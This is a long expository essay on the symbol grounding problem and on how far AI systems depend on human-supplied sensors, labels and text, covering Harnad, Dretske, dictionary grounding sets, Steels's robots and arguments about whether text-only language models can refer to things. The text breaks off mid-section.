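# The symbol grounding problem and AI systems' dependence on human-supplied sensors, data and instruments

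## What is the symbol grounding problem, and what do people supply to an AI system?

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a machine's symbols or internal states can be about things in the world without a person to interpret them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in the 1980s and gave its standard statement in 1990, when the leading approach to artificial intelligence was to write programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Language models have revived interest in the problem because they can learn to write about rainstorms and uranium from text alone.

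The symbol grounding problem comes with a more practical question about how much AI systems depend on what people supply. Almost everything that reaches an AI system from outside comes through something people made, such as a camera, a file of measurements or an archive of writing. A system might owe its concepts to these things and might be unable to improve without them.

Suppose a hospital installs a language model on a ward. An electronic thermometer in the mouth of a patient in bed 4 sends the model the number 38.9, and the model writes "bed 4 has a fever" in the patient's record. The nurse who reads the record takes the sentence to be about the patient. The symbol grounding problem is the question of whether anything inside the model is also about the patient, or whether the nurse supplies all of the meaning. A related question is what the manufacturer, the hospital and the model's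 developers had to provide before the model could write the sentence.

### Harnad's dictionary and his remedy

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) defined a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, that are combined by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes and that can be systematically interpreted as being about something. The rules don't use this interpretation. For example, a program with a rule that leads from the token "fever" to "call a doctor" would run exactly as before if its programmer replaced "fever" with "xq7" throughout.

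Harnad illustrated the problem with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone looks up one string of characters, finds other strings, looks those up, and never reaches anything but more characters. Harnad called this version difficult. Cryptologists have managed something close to it with ancient languages and secret codes, but they had a first language, experience of the world, and guesses about what an enemy government is likely to write about. A learner with no first language has none of this. Harnad thought that version was impossible and a better match for a program made only of symbols. He offered no proof, and the example relies mainly on intuition. He also thought more text would not help. A footnote extends the claim to all of Chinese literature, every computer program, and anything else that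 people can put into symbols, which is close to what language models now train on.

Defenders of symbolic AI such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected in the right way to things outside it. Harnad answered that finding the right kind of connection is very nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. On the ward, a cable that sends the program the characters "38.9" gives it another string of characters but no ability to tell hot bodies from cool ones.

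Harnad's remedy has three layers, which a system has to build from the bottom up.

- Iconic representations are analog copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing them a system can judge whether two inputs are the same and how far they differ. It cannot yet identify anything, because the copies blend into one another.
- Categorical representations keep only those features of the copies that reliably separate the members of a category from whatever one might confuse with them, for instance horses from mules and donkeys. The system attaches a name to each category.
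- Symbolic representations are strings of these names. A system that has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can take in the description "zebra = horse & stripes", and the new word inherits the grounding of the old ones. In principle the system could then recognise a zebra at first sight.

A machine with its own sense of warmth might similarly learn "hot" and "body" from experience and "fever" from a description. How many words it would have to learn from experience before definitions could supply the rest is a separate question. Harnad proposed a neural network for the middle layer. The network would receive the sensory copies and feedback on their names, and adjust its connections until it sorted the copies correctly. A person or some other source would still have to provide those names.

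He also limited the problem to attempts to model minds. An engineer whose ungrounded symbols work well enough has no reason to ground them. A ward model that writes accurate records, for example, is useful whether or not its symbols are grounded.

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating characters. The thought experiment is about whether such a man or machine understands anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that Searle aimed it at neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad asked instead how a system's symbols could have meaning, whether or not the system understands, and he expected to find an answer.

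### Why the problem returns for language models

A language model learns to use the word "fever" from text rather than from hand-written rules. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a position in a space of many dimensions. It uses the vectors of the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable in that context. After training on hundreds of billions of words, tokens that appear in similar contexts have vectors that lie close together. "Fever" would probably end up near "temperature" and "chills".

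Patterns of word use shape a vector, so it is not arbitrary in the way that "xq7" is. But these patterns only relate words to other words. The nearness of "fever" to "chills" is a relation between two lists of numbers, and even a complete set of such relations leaves open what the vectors stand for, if they stand for anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem.

Harnad's 1990 paper exempted neural networks from the symbol grounding problem, as long as they were not intended to be symbol systems. But he had in mind networks that worked on sensory input, whereas a network that works on text starts from tokens as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary. In *Vector Grounding?*, a blog post about the newer paper, Harnad (2023) does not accept that vectors are a different case. A computer manipulates mathematical notation by its shape too, which in his view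 makes vectors symbols like any others. Whether vectors count as symbols matters little here, since both sides agree that turning words into numbers does not by itself connect them with anything.

### Five things "grounding" can mean

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different relations, and people arguing about language models often switch from one to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of these relations.

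| Sense | What it connects | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Fever" and the patient's raised temperature |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Fever" and the feel of a hot forehead |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Fever" and "temperature", "high", "chills" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' uses of a word | Nurse and model settle that "high" means above 38 °C |
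| Epistemic | A word and an entry in a store of facts | "Fever" and a medical database's list of causes |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds each tie a representation to another representation, whose meaning still needs explaining. For example, a database entry about fever can help only if it is already about fever. Relational grounding has a further problem. Any number of networks of words could be internally coherent, so something beyond the words has to pick out the network that fits the actual world. They make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

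A thought experiment separates sensorimotor grounding from referential grounding. Suppose an implant, the "sensorigraph", records everything a person senses and does from birth, and engineers train a model on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds of each. The model's representation of "fever" would be linked to hot foreheads, the sight of thermometers and the sound of coughing, so it would have ample sensorimotor grounding. But the model would have learned only from records of what people sensed and did, and we would still need a further argument to show that its states are about fevers.

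In Harnad's scheme, the sensory copy is the last link in a causal chain that starts at the object, so his version of sensorimotor grounding already connects to the world. In 2023 he also agreed that grounding concerns the things words refer to. He disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whose contact with those things counts. Harnad accepts that a system can learn a word's meaning from a description (indirect grounding), but only if it can itself recognise and handle what enough other words name (direct grounding). Coelho Mollo and Millière allow the connection to run through other people. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), holds that a text-only model can refer to things if training has selected its internal states for the information they carry about the world.

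### Channels, and what people put into them

A channel is any physical path through which the outside world changes a system's internal states. Examples include the thermometer with its cable, a collection of text, and a test result that somebody feeds back to a model.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict account of what it takes for a signal to carry information along such a path. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that a source s has the property F when

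P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. The signal has to make certain something that was not certain before, and it has to do so because of a lawful dependence. Say the patients in beds 4 and 5 both happen to be at 38.9. The thermometer in bed 4 carries information about the patient in bed 4, because it would not show 38.9 unless that patient were at that temperature. It carries none about the patient in bed 5, even though the number is right for both.

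Certainty is a demanding requirement, but Dretske had a reason for it: with a lower threshold, information could be lost along a channel even if every link met the threshold. This matters for long channels, such as the one a reading takes from body to probe to circuit to record to model. If information needed a probability of only 0.9, two links of 0.91 would each pass, but the pair together could be as low as about 0.83. Dretske thought real instruments reach certainty only against a background that people treat as fixed, such as the meter's spring keeping its stiffness and the leads keeping their resistance. He called these background facts channel conditions. In a hospital, they stay fixed because people maintain them.

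People supply the sensor. A manufacturer chose a component whose electrical resistance changes with heat, so the model receives temperatures and not, say, the smell of the patient's breath. People also choose which patients the system records, how often, to how many decimal places and with what note attached. The note matters because "38.9" alone doesn't distinguish a patient from a cup of tea. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Dretske on introspection*, quote Dretske's observation that a thermometer represents how hot its surroundings are but not what they are. They object that a smart thermostat does display that it is 66° downstairs, though whoever installed it presumably entered the word "downstairs", just as someone on the ward entered "bed 4".

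Calibration establishes the value that each reading stands for. The probe yields only an electrical resistance, and somebody had to compare it with known temperatures before the display could show degrees. Labels are the names or verdicts that people attach to data, as when a doctor marks which past patients turned out to have an infection. They serve the same function as feedback on names in Harnad's scheme. Goals and rewards determine what counts as success in training. A developer might train the ward model to predict the next word of medical notes, then reward it for alarms that nurses judged worthwhile. A different reward could lead the same model to draw different distinctions from the same thermometer's readings. People also have to supply batteries and electricity, clean the probes, repeat the calibration, and put the thermometer back when it slips out.

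People supply at least as much to a text-only model as to one with a thermometer. When a nurse takes a temperature and writes "feverish overnight", and the note ends up in a training corpus, the nurse has already done the measuring, selecting and labelling. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that any grounding available to these models is "human-delivered", and that they can only subtract from it, by hallucinating. The second claim holds at most for text-only models, since a model connected to a ward thermometer also receives readings that nobody has yet put into words. In a blog post on their finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people depend on the same sort of mediation when they learn about quarks or ancient cities. They concede that language models depend on it completely, which is a substantial difference from living things.

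### Who built it, who runs it, who gives it meaning

Who built a channel, who keeps it running, and who gives its readings their meaning are three separate questions. People do all three for a bare thermometer, which may be why the questions are so often confused.

A nurse who reads 38.9 on a thermometer and thinks "fever" is thinking about the patient, even though she did not build the thermometer and may not know how it works. Nobody would credit her thought to the manufacturer. So the fact that people built a model's sensors does not by itself show that the model's states have only borrowed meaning. A channel that nobody built does not guarantee meaning either, since smoke carries information about fire without representing it.

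When people stop maintaining an instrument, its readings can lose information but keep their meaning. If the hospital stops calibrating the thermometer, it may drift until it shows 37.0 for a patient at 39.0. On Dretske's definition, the reading no longer carries the information that the patient is at 37.0, because information cannot be false. But it still means 37.0, and is therefore wrong. Dretske explains, in lines that Byrne and Paul quote, that a gauge's reading means whatever would be the case if the gauge were working properly. A neglected thermometer can therefore mislead people, and it cannot detect its own error.

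Whether a device is "working properly" depends on its function. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*, Dretske says a household thermometer has "a function we give it". But a function need not come from a person. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and on the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, natural selection gave it to them.

A trained model falls between the two. People choose the training goal, but they do not assign functions to its internal states and often cannot tell what those states do. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, argues that the meaning still comes entirely from the people who write the corpus, set the targets and interpret the outputs. He writes that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that point, since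 they claim only that some of a model's states are about things, not that the model understands them. A second commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, makes the stronger objection that engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves well, and a person judges its success too. If choosing the standard of success is enough to make meaning borrowed, the ward model's "fever" gets its meaning from whoever designed the rewards. Otherwise, people could build every part of a channel and maintain it for years without giving the model's states their meaning.

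## How much must a system learn for itself before its words mean something to it?

On Harnad's view, a system can learn words from descriptions (indirect grounding) only after it has learned other words by dealing with the things they name (direct grounding). How many words does a system have to learn directly, and what must it be able to do to learn them?

### Learning from experience and from descriptions

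Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, imagines a world that contains only mushrooms, where people live by finding and eating them. Some mushrooms are edible, and others look much the same but make the eater a little sick. A forager who eats the wrong kind feels ill, and one who leaves a good mushroom goes hungry while a friend eats well. These consequences train the forager's internal networks until they pick out features that separate the two kinds. Those features may fail in a new territory, and then the forager has to learn again. Once the forager can tell the two kinds apart, it is easy to learn that other people call one of them "toadstools".

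Descriptions can take a learner well beyond what it has observed. Harnad's example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone points their senses or a measuring instrument at it. Nobody could ever observe one, but in his view the term is as well grounded as "zebra", provided that "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in the description are grounded. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014), which Harnad co-wrote, treats new sensations as an exception. Someone who has never smelled anything acetic has to do so to know what "acetic" refers to.

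*Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), by the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, describes a small neural network in which Harnad, Cangelosi and Greco simulated two kinds of learning. The network had 49 input units that served as a crude retina, six input units for words, and five hidden units. The researchers first trained it to sort pictures of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. They called these two stages "sensorimotor toil". In the last stage, which they called "symbolic theft", they taught the network to combine the names it had learned with new ones, as in "square is symmetric", so that the new names were linked to the retina through the old ones. The simulation used only nine images, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works for a whole language.

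Indirect grounding requires the words in a description to be grounded for the learner, but not for the source. In his 2025 comment *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad concludes that an ungrounded language model can teach a person or a suitable robot what a zebra is. The model could not learn the word in the same way, because it has no directly grounded words to build on. Harnad was replying to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, who argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. He calls what the models do "cheating", because they extract patterns from an enormous amount of text written by people whose words are grounded.

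### Why Harnad requires action

In 1990 Harnad set motor skills aside and assumed that his account of sensing would carry over to them. He now treats action as essential. In the 2025 comment, he writes that a system has to be able to do things with what its words refer to, as well as receive input from them and name them. The mushroom example suggests one reason, which is that learning by trial and error requires action. The forager learns which mushrooms are poisonous by eating some.

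Harnad gave another reason in 1993. A network that attached the right name to every pattern on its sensors would still be only "a static sensory classifying device". He wanted the names to combine into sentences, and the system's interactions with the world to fit those sentences. A robot that met these conditions and produced "the cat is on the mat" could also find the cat, and it would pick out cats whether or not anyone interpreted its words.

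Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, distinguishes two versions of the Turing test that reflect this difference.

- T2 is the verbal test. A system passes if nobody can tell its use of written language from a normal person's.
- T3 is the robotic test. A system passes if nobody can tell either its use of language or its ability to recognise and act on things from a normal person's, and if the first ability is grounded in the second.

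Harnad thinks Searle's Chinese room shows that a program could pass T2, the text-only Turing test, without understanding anything, since a computation is the same whatever carries it out, including Searle working by hand. But seeing and grasping are not just computation. Searle could follow the rules in a robot's program without becoming the robot, so his argument does not apply to T3, the robotic version of the test. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (Müller, 2015) summarises Searle's reply to the robot case that cameras and microphones would only send more Chinese into the room. That is true of what reaches the man in the room, but Harnad's point is that the man is then only one part of the system, so we can infer little about the rest from his failure to understand.

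In 1993 Harnad wrote that a T3 robot might have no meanings and an ungrounded system might have some, and that he was only betting on T3. Passing T3 also requires a system to do everything a normal person can do, so the test can't be used to find out how much less would be enough. The mushroom example supports a weaker requirement, that the system must try things and correct itself based on the results. A ward model that raised alarms and learned from what nurses then found at the bedside would arguably meet this requirement for a few words.

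### How many words does a learner need?

The problem of the Chinese dictionary can be stated mathematically by representing a dictionary as a directed graph. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word used in a definition to the word it defines. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues include only content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and leave out function words such as "not" and "if", which have uses but do not name anything.

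If a learner already knows a set of words U, another word is definable from U when every word in its definition is either in U or itself definable from U. U is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable from it. A grounding set of the smallest possible size is called a minimal grounding set, or MinSet.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every cycle. A cycle is a chain of definitions that leads back to its starting word. If a learner knows no word in some cycle, each word in it depends on another unknown word, so the learner can't learn any of them from definitions. If the learner knows a word in every cycle, the unknown words form no cycle among themselves. At least one of them must then have a definition made entirely of known words, because otherwise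 we could trace unknown words back forever, which is impossible in a finite dictionary without a cycle. The learner looks up that word and repeats the process until no unknown words are left.

Here is a toy dictionary of seven words.

| Word | Definition | Content words in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| hot | more than warm | warm |
| warm | not cold | cold |
| cold | not warm and not hot | warm, hot |
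| fire | hot flames | hot, flame |
| flame | what is in a fire | fire |
| ash | what is in a fire once it is cold | fire, cold |
| grey | like ash | ash |

No definition uses "grey", so we can remove it without making any other word harder to learn. After that, no remaining definition uses "ash", so we remove that too. The five words left are the kernel: "hot", "warm", "cold", "fire" and "flame". Each helps to define another word in the kernel.

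Within the kernel, "hot", "warm" and "cold" form the core because their definitions lead to one another and depend on no word outside the group. "Fire" and "flame" also define each other, but "fire" depends on "hot", so the pair is a satellite, a small group inside the kernel but outside the core.

"Warm" and "cold" form one cycle, and "fire" and "flame" form another. The cycles share no words, so a grounding set needs at least one word from each. "Warm" and "fire" are enough, because a learner who knows them can look up "hot", then "cold", "flame", "ash" and "grey". There are four MinSets, since "cold" can replace "warm" and "flame" can replace "fire". "Hot" and "fire" would not work, because "warm" and "cold" would still depend on each other. Knowing the entire core would not be enough either, as it would leave "fire" and "flame" undefined. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon*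 (2013) reports the same pattern in real dictionaries, where the core is not a grounding set and each MinSet lies partly in the core and partly in the satellites.

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues analysed four English dictionaries, using only the first meaning of each word.

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Core | Satellites | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 2,009 | 232 | 373 |
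| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 1,786 | 540 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 7,977 | 2,978 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 6,392 | 3,410 | 1,094 |

The MinSets contain 1.3 to 1.5 percent of the words. Finding one is NP-hard, meaning that the computing time of every known exact method grows explosively with the size of the graph in the worst case. The researchers found exact solutions for the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, several days of computation gave sets close to the smallest possible, so the true minimum may be slightly lower than the table shows.

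These numbers are surprisingly small. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries for people with a limited English vocabulary tried to define every word using about 2,000 common ones, but did not quite succeed. In his 2025 comment, Harnad says a person needs as few as 1,000 grounded words, mostly ones that children learn early. He says language models have not grounded even one MinSet.

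The method counts a word as learned once the learner knows all the content words in its definition, even if the definition is poor. In the toy dictionary, "what is in a fire" describes a burning log as well as a flame. The method also assumes the learner understands function words, but a learner who doesn't know how to use "not" could not get from "cold" to "warm". Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues therefore say that a grounding set is enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice. They also used only the first meaning of each word, which left out between 36 and 63 percent of the meanings, depending on the dictionary. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) lists this omission and the computing time as limitations of the earlier work. I expect a count that included every meaning would be higher, since the learner would have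 more meanings to acquire.

The MinSet words are also not the easiest to teach by pointing. Between 51 and 84 percent of each MinSet comes from the core. These words are more frequent than other core words and people learn them younger, but they are less concrete. A learner can ground extra words and isn't confined to one MinSet, but it still has to break every cycle in the core, so it cannot start from the names of visible objects alone. Harnad's account therefore needs direct experience to ground some fairly abstract words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that a teacher could illustrate "misfortune" with examples of good and bad luck, though they think people more often learn such words from definitions.

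### A stricter standard

In the mushroom world, the forager learns of its mistakes from its environment, but in most experiments a person corrects the machine. Taddeo and Floridi argue that this person supplies the meaning. They propose that any solution to the symbol grounding problem must meet a three-part "zero semantical commitment condition".

- Nobody may build meanings into the system from the start.
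- Nobody who already has meanings may supply them from outside.
- The system may have other resources of its own, including algorithms, sensors and motors, as long as these do not already contain meanings.

The condition allows a camera, even one that people built, but it is much stricter about what people usually do with the camera's output. Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot called PERC that has a video camera and follows Harnad's 1990 proposal. They ask where PERC would get a category such as "quadruped animal". If a trainer shows it labelled examples, the category comes from the trainer. If PERC's networks group the images without labels, the networks still need built-in biases towards some features, and a person has to check whether the groups make sense.

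Taddeo and Floridi extend the objection to learning from rewards. Ron Sun's CLARION system learns by trial and error which actions achieve its goals, but the programmer sets those goals and decides what counts as success. They think artificial evolution does not help either, because the programmer chooses the environment and the formula that determines which candidates survive. They rejected all eight proposals they examined. They accept that engineers may be able to ground a machine's symbols somehow, but they ask whether a machine can do it autonomously.

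### Steels's robots

The AI researcher Luc Steels agrees that labels are not enough to give a system's words meaning for it. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, could obey an instruction to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid, but its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean in practice. Later robots learned such words from examples that people had selected and named. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) says that people supplied the meanings in both cases. He claims that his own robots solve the problem because they invent both their categories and their words.

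His team worked with swivelling cameras, then robot dogs and Sony's QRIO, a humanoid 60 centimetres tall. In one experiment, robots played a guessing game with coloured samples on a table.

1. One robot becomes the speaker and picks a sample. It looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. Each category is a region around a stored example, or prototype. If no category works, the robot creates a new one.
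2. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado" or "bolima".
3. The other robot, the hearer, finds the sample that best matches its own category for that word and points to it. If the word is new, the hearer has to work out its meaning from feedback after the game fails.
4. If the hearer points to the right sample, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the link they used.

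The robots start with no categories and no words. The population consists of 20 software agents, which can take turns in the same robot bodies. Successful words spread until the agents share a vocabulary and almost always communicate successfully. Their colour categories also become more alike. Agents that practise telling colours apart without talking also learn to do so, but their categories differ more from one agent to another.

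The words in Steels's colour game meet the zero semantical commitment condition, since no person supplies them. Taddeo and Floridi had objected that an earlier guessing game, by Steels and Paul Vogt, assumed the robots' symbols were already grounded and showed only how two robots could come to share them. They compared this to giving the same Chinese dictionary to several learners at once. The objection has less force against the colour game, where the robots form their categories from camera input as they play. But Steels's team still supplied the rules of the game, the standard of success and the procedure for updating the links. Taddeo and Floridi counted goals and rewards as supplied meaning in CLARION's case, so by the same reasoning Steels's robots fail the condition.

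Müller questions the robots' success by asking "'success' to whom?" The programmers defined success and chose the settings that let the robots achieve it. He accepts that the robots partly model how language works, but adds that a model of lactation does not produce milk.

Steels's own account of meaning makes this a serious problem for him. He says that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, for example for survival. The colours of mushrooms are meaningful to someone who uses them to avoid poison. When Steels presented the work at a workshop, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gain by aligning their words. Steels answered that otherwise they would fail to communicate. His answer explains why alignment helps them win the game, but not why winning should matter to them. The experiments show that machines can develop a shared vocabulary, tied to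 what their cameras detect, without anyone labelling the data, but not that the words are important to the robots in Steels's sense.

### Can anything meet the condition?

Müller also thinks that Taddeo and Floridi ask for the impossible. A symbol has meaning only if it can be used correctly or incorrectly, and he argues that this distinction requires a goal. If people may neither build goals into a system nor supply them later, the system can have no goals and therefore no meanings.

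Müller applies this to Taddeo and Floridi's own solution. *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007) proposes that a machine's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that correlate with its actions. A simple device that follows walls could have such states, and its purpose would play no part in what they mean. Müller replies that without a goal the device has nothing to get right, so its states mean no more than a sunflower's turning towards the sun, but that if the device has a goal, it breaks the condition.

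A related objection is that a symbol can never misrepresent anything if it simply stands for whichever internal state goes with it, whereas even a thermometer can show the wrong temperature if it is badly calibrated. It is also unclear what the device would use its symbols for, since it could follow walls just as well without them.

Müller points out that the condition also seems to rule out any explanation of how a species evolved the capacity for meaning, because evolution gives each new animal something innate. People themselves might fail the condition, so it is a poor reason to deny that words can mean something to a machine.

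### The parity argument

This comparison with people leads to a more general argument, which runs as follows.

1. People's words are about things in the world.
2. People did not design their own eyes, and hardly any of them invented their own words. Evolution supplied the eyes, and communities supply the words.
3. So a speaker's words can be about things even though the speaker's senses and vocabulary came from elsewhere.
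4. So the fact that people built a machine's camera does not, by itself, prevent the machine's words from being about things.

The example of the nurse and her thermometer supports the same conclusion, which removes one objection to machine meaning but doesn't show that any machine has it. Harnad's 1990 account fits the argument, since he allows that some of the detectors people use to recognise categories may be innate. Even Taddeo and Floridi's condition permits sensors that someone else built.

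Taddeo and Floridi resist the comparison between machines and children where language is concerned. They say we can assume an innate predisposition for language, an existing language and a community that speaks it when we explain how a child learns to talk, but we can't assume that a machine has the capacity for meaning, because that is what we are trying to explain. This is a fair demand on a theory, but a machine's words could have meaning before anyone had explained how, just as children's words did.

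Another reply is that engineers have meanings to pass on, while evolution does not. An engineer who chooses training data or a reward has a result in mind. But so do parents who teach a child the word "dog", and the word still comes to mean something to the child. So the supplier's knowledge can't make the difference, and what the learner can do with what it receives matters more. A child can see dogs, approach them and be corrected about them, whereas a text-only model receives only words. The parity argument is therefore stronger for a robot with a camera than for a text-only model.

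The best reply is that organisms have needs of their own. A forager who mistakes a toadstool for a mushroom gets sick, but when a ward model mistakes a healthy patient for a feverish one, the patient and the nurses suffer the consequences. Müller reports a version of this objection from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who holds that robots like Steels's have no desires because they have no precarious life to maintain.

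Could engineers build needs into a system? Kismet, a robotic head from MIT, had internal variables called drives, such as its level of engagement with its surroundings, and it acted to keep them within set limits. Taddeo and Floridi describe how a trainer could teach it the word "green" by showing it a green object, naming the colour, hiding the object and bringing it back when Kismet asked for it. They object that designers built in the drives and the trainer supplied the link between word and object. By the parity argument, neither point separates Kismet from people, since evolution built in hunger and parents teach children words. But a person who goes without food eventually dies, whereas an unmet drive in Kismet is only a variable outside its set limits.

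The parity argument therefore does not refute the reply from needs, but that reply has little to do with who made the sensors. A robot that had to find its own electricity and repair its own parts would have something at stake even with a shop-bought camera. Growing its own sensor, as a few devices have, might not give a device anything at stake.

Whether meaning requires such stakes is less clear. They are not sufficient for it, because plants, as Müller notes, have goals but no symbols. His argument that meaning needs a standard of correct use may show that a system needs some goal, but it doesn't show that the system has to suffer when it fails. If training can set the standard, a machine's words could mean something to it even if failure could not harm it.

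## Can a system trained only on text refer to things in the world?

Text-only models are a hard case for the idea that training can give a machine's words their meaning. Such a model has never taken a patient's temperature or picked a mushroom, and most of its training feedback depends only on how well it predicts the next token. Its words might still refer to things if text contains enough information about the world, and if a system can inherit a word's reference from the people who used it before.

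### The octopus

The best-known argument that a system trained only on text cannot refer to things in the world comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, such as the objects people talk about or what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning because it trains on form alone.

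Bender and Koller imagine two English-speaking castaways, A and B, who live on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. When a bear attacks A, A begs for advice on how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would give itself away, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

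This last step is a prediction about performance, and it has not held up. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, adds two more islanders, who have become experts at fending off bears with sticks and telegraph each other about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give A good advice without any contact with sticks, because it would have heard conversations on the right subject. Gubelmann also cites Sahlgren and Carlsson, who point out that most people would give poor advice on bears, yet nobody doubts that they understand the words. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that current language models often give plausible answers when asked how to build a coconut catapult, another of Bender and Koller's test questions.

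In their own version of the story, the octopus need not be caught. If it never is, it has passed T2, Harnad's verbal Turing test. Many readers will still feel that its "coconut" is not about coconuts, but no failed task supports that intuition, so the argument depends on the premise that text contains only form.

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that form and meaning separate so cleanly. Sentences often mirror the situations they describe. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for closely related things tend to appear next to each other. A reader could not learn what a coconut is from these patterns, but they show that the world shapes linguistic form in ways a learner could pick up.

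### What can a learner recover from assertions?

Merrill and colleagues (2021) formalized Bender and Koller's question. They studied what a learner can gain from assertions, which are pieces of text that give indirect clues to what expressions mean, such as a line of code asserting that 2 + 2 equals 4. A learner "emulates" a language's meanings if it can represent each expression in a way that preserves relations between expressions, such as having the same meaning, even if it does not know what any expression stands for.

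Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise the two main results. One is that assertions are enough for emulation if the language has a strong form of "semantic transparency", which roughly means that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Arithmetic has this property, so a learner that can find out which equalities hold will put "2 + 2", "1 + 3" and "4" in one group and "5" in another. It needs to check each pair only once, because the values never change.

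The second result is that emulating the meanings of a language may be uncomputable if an expression's value can change with its context. No program is guaranteed to find the right representations for every such language. In computer code, for example, "n + 1" equals "4" after the line "n = 3" but not after the line "n = 7". To establish that two expressions always mean the same thing, a learner has to know that they agree in every possible context. There may be infinitely many contexts, so a finite number of checks might never be enough.

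Ordinary language depends heavily on context. "She has a fever" can be about a different patient each time a nurse writes it. The second result is therefore relevant to language models, but it rules out only a guarantee of complete success. A model could still get most expressions right in most contexts, as people do.

Neither result settles whether a learner's words refer to anything. A learner that emulated arithmetic perfectly would group "2 + 2" with "4", but nothing in that grouping would connect the expressions to numbers or to anything else outside the text. It would have relational grounding, in which words connect only with other words.

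### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé offer a different formal argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They compare how a person and a language model get from a question to claims about the world. They treat a claim, or proposition, as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The patient in bed 4 has a fever", for instance, is the set of possible worlds in which that patient has a fever. W is the set of all possible worlds, and Pred(W) is the set of propositions about them.

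Both routes start with a person in some situation h, who has a question and some background knowledge. H is the set of such situations.

- **The human route** is H → C → Pred(W). The person consults written content (C) and interprets it, which yields propositions.
- **The model's route** is H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W). The person writes a prompt, which software turns into tokens (C′). The next step pairs the prompt with one particular model from the set of possible trained models (G). The model produces an output (O), which is a string of tokens, and the person interprets the string as one or more propositions.

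Each arrow is a relation, so one starting point can lead to several results, as when a question has several phrasings or a sentence has several readings. Another arrow, which the model's route lacks, runs directly from H to W and represents experience, such as seeing that snow is white.

The model is "sound" in situation h if every proposition it yields is also in the human set:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

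Suppose Alice asks for the main inputs to photosynthesis, and the human route yields light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" is sound, although its answer is incomplete. A model that answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound, and the framework classifies "soil" as a hallucination.

Soundness measures agreement with people's sources, which can be wrong, so a model that repeats an error from those sources is still sound. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna answered a programming question correctly. This is a failure under the framework because the company's documents don't cover programming. By the same definition, a true discovery would be a hallucination if nobody could have drawn it from existing content.

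The paper proves two propositions, the first of which concerns ambiguous prompts. One nurse might type "Is 38 too hot?" about a patient, and another might type the same words about a bath. If the model answers only with propositions in the human set for both questions, it is sound for both nurses, because anything in the overlap of several sets is in each of them. The converse holds if no two situations lead to the same prompt.

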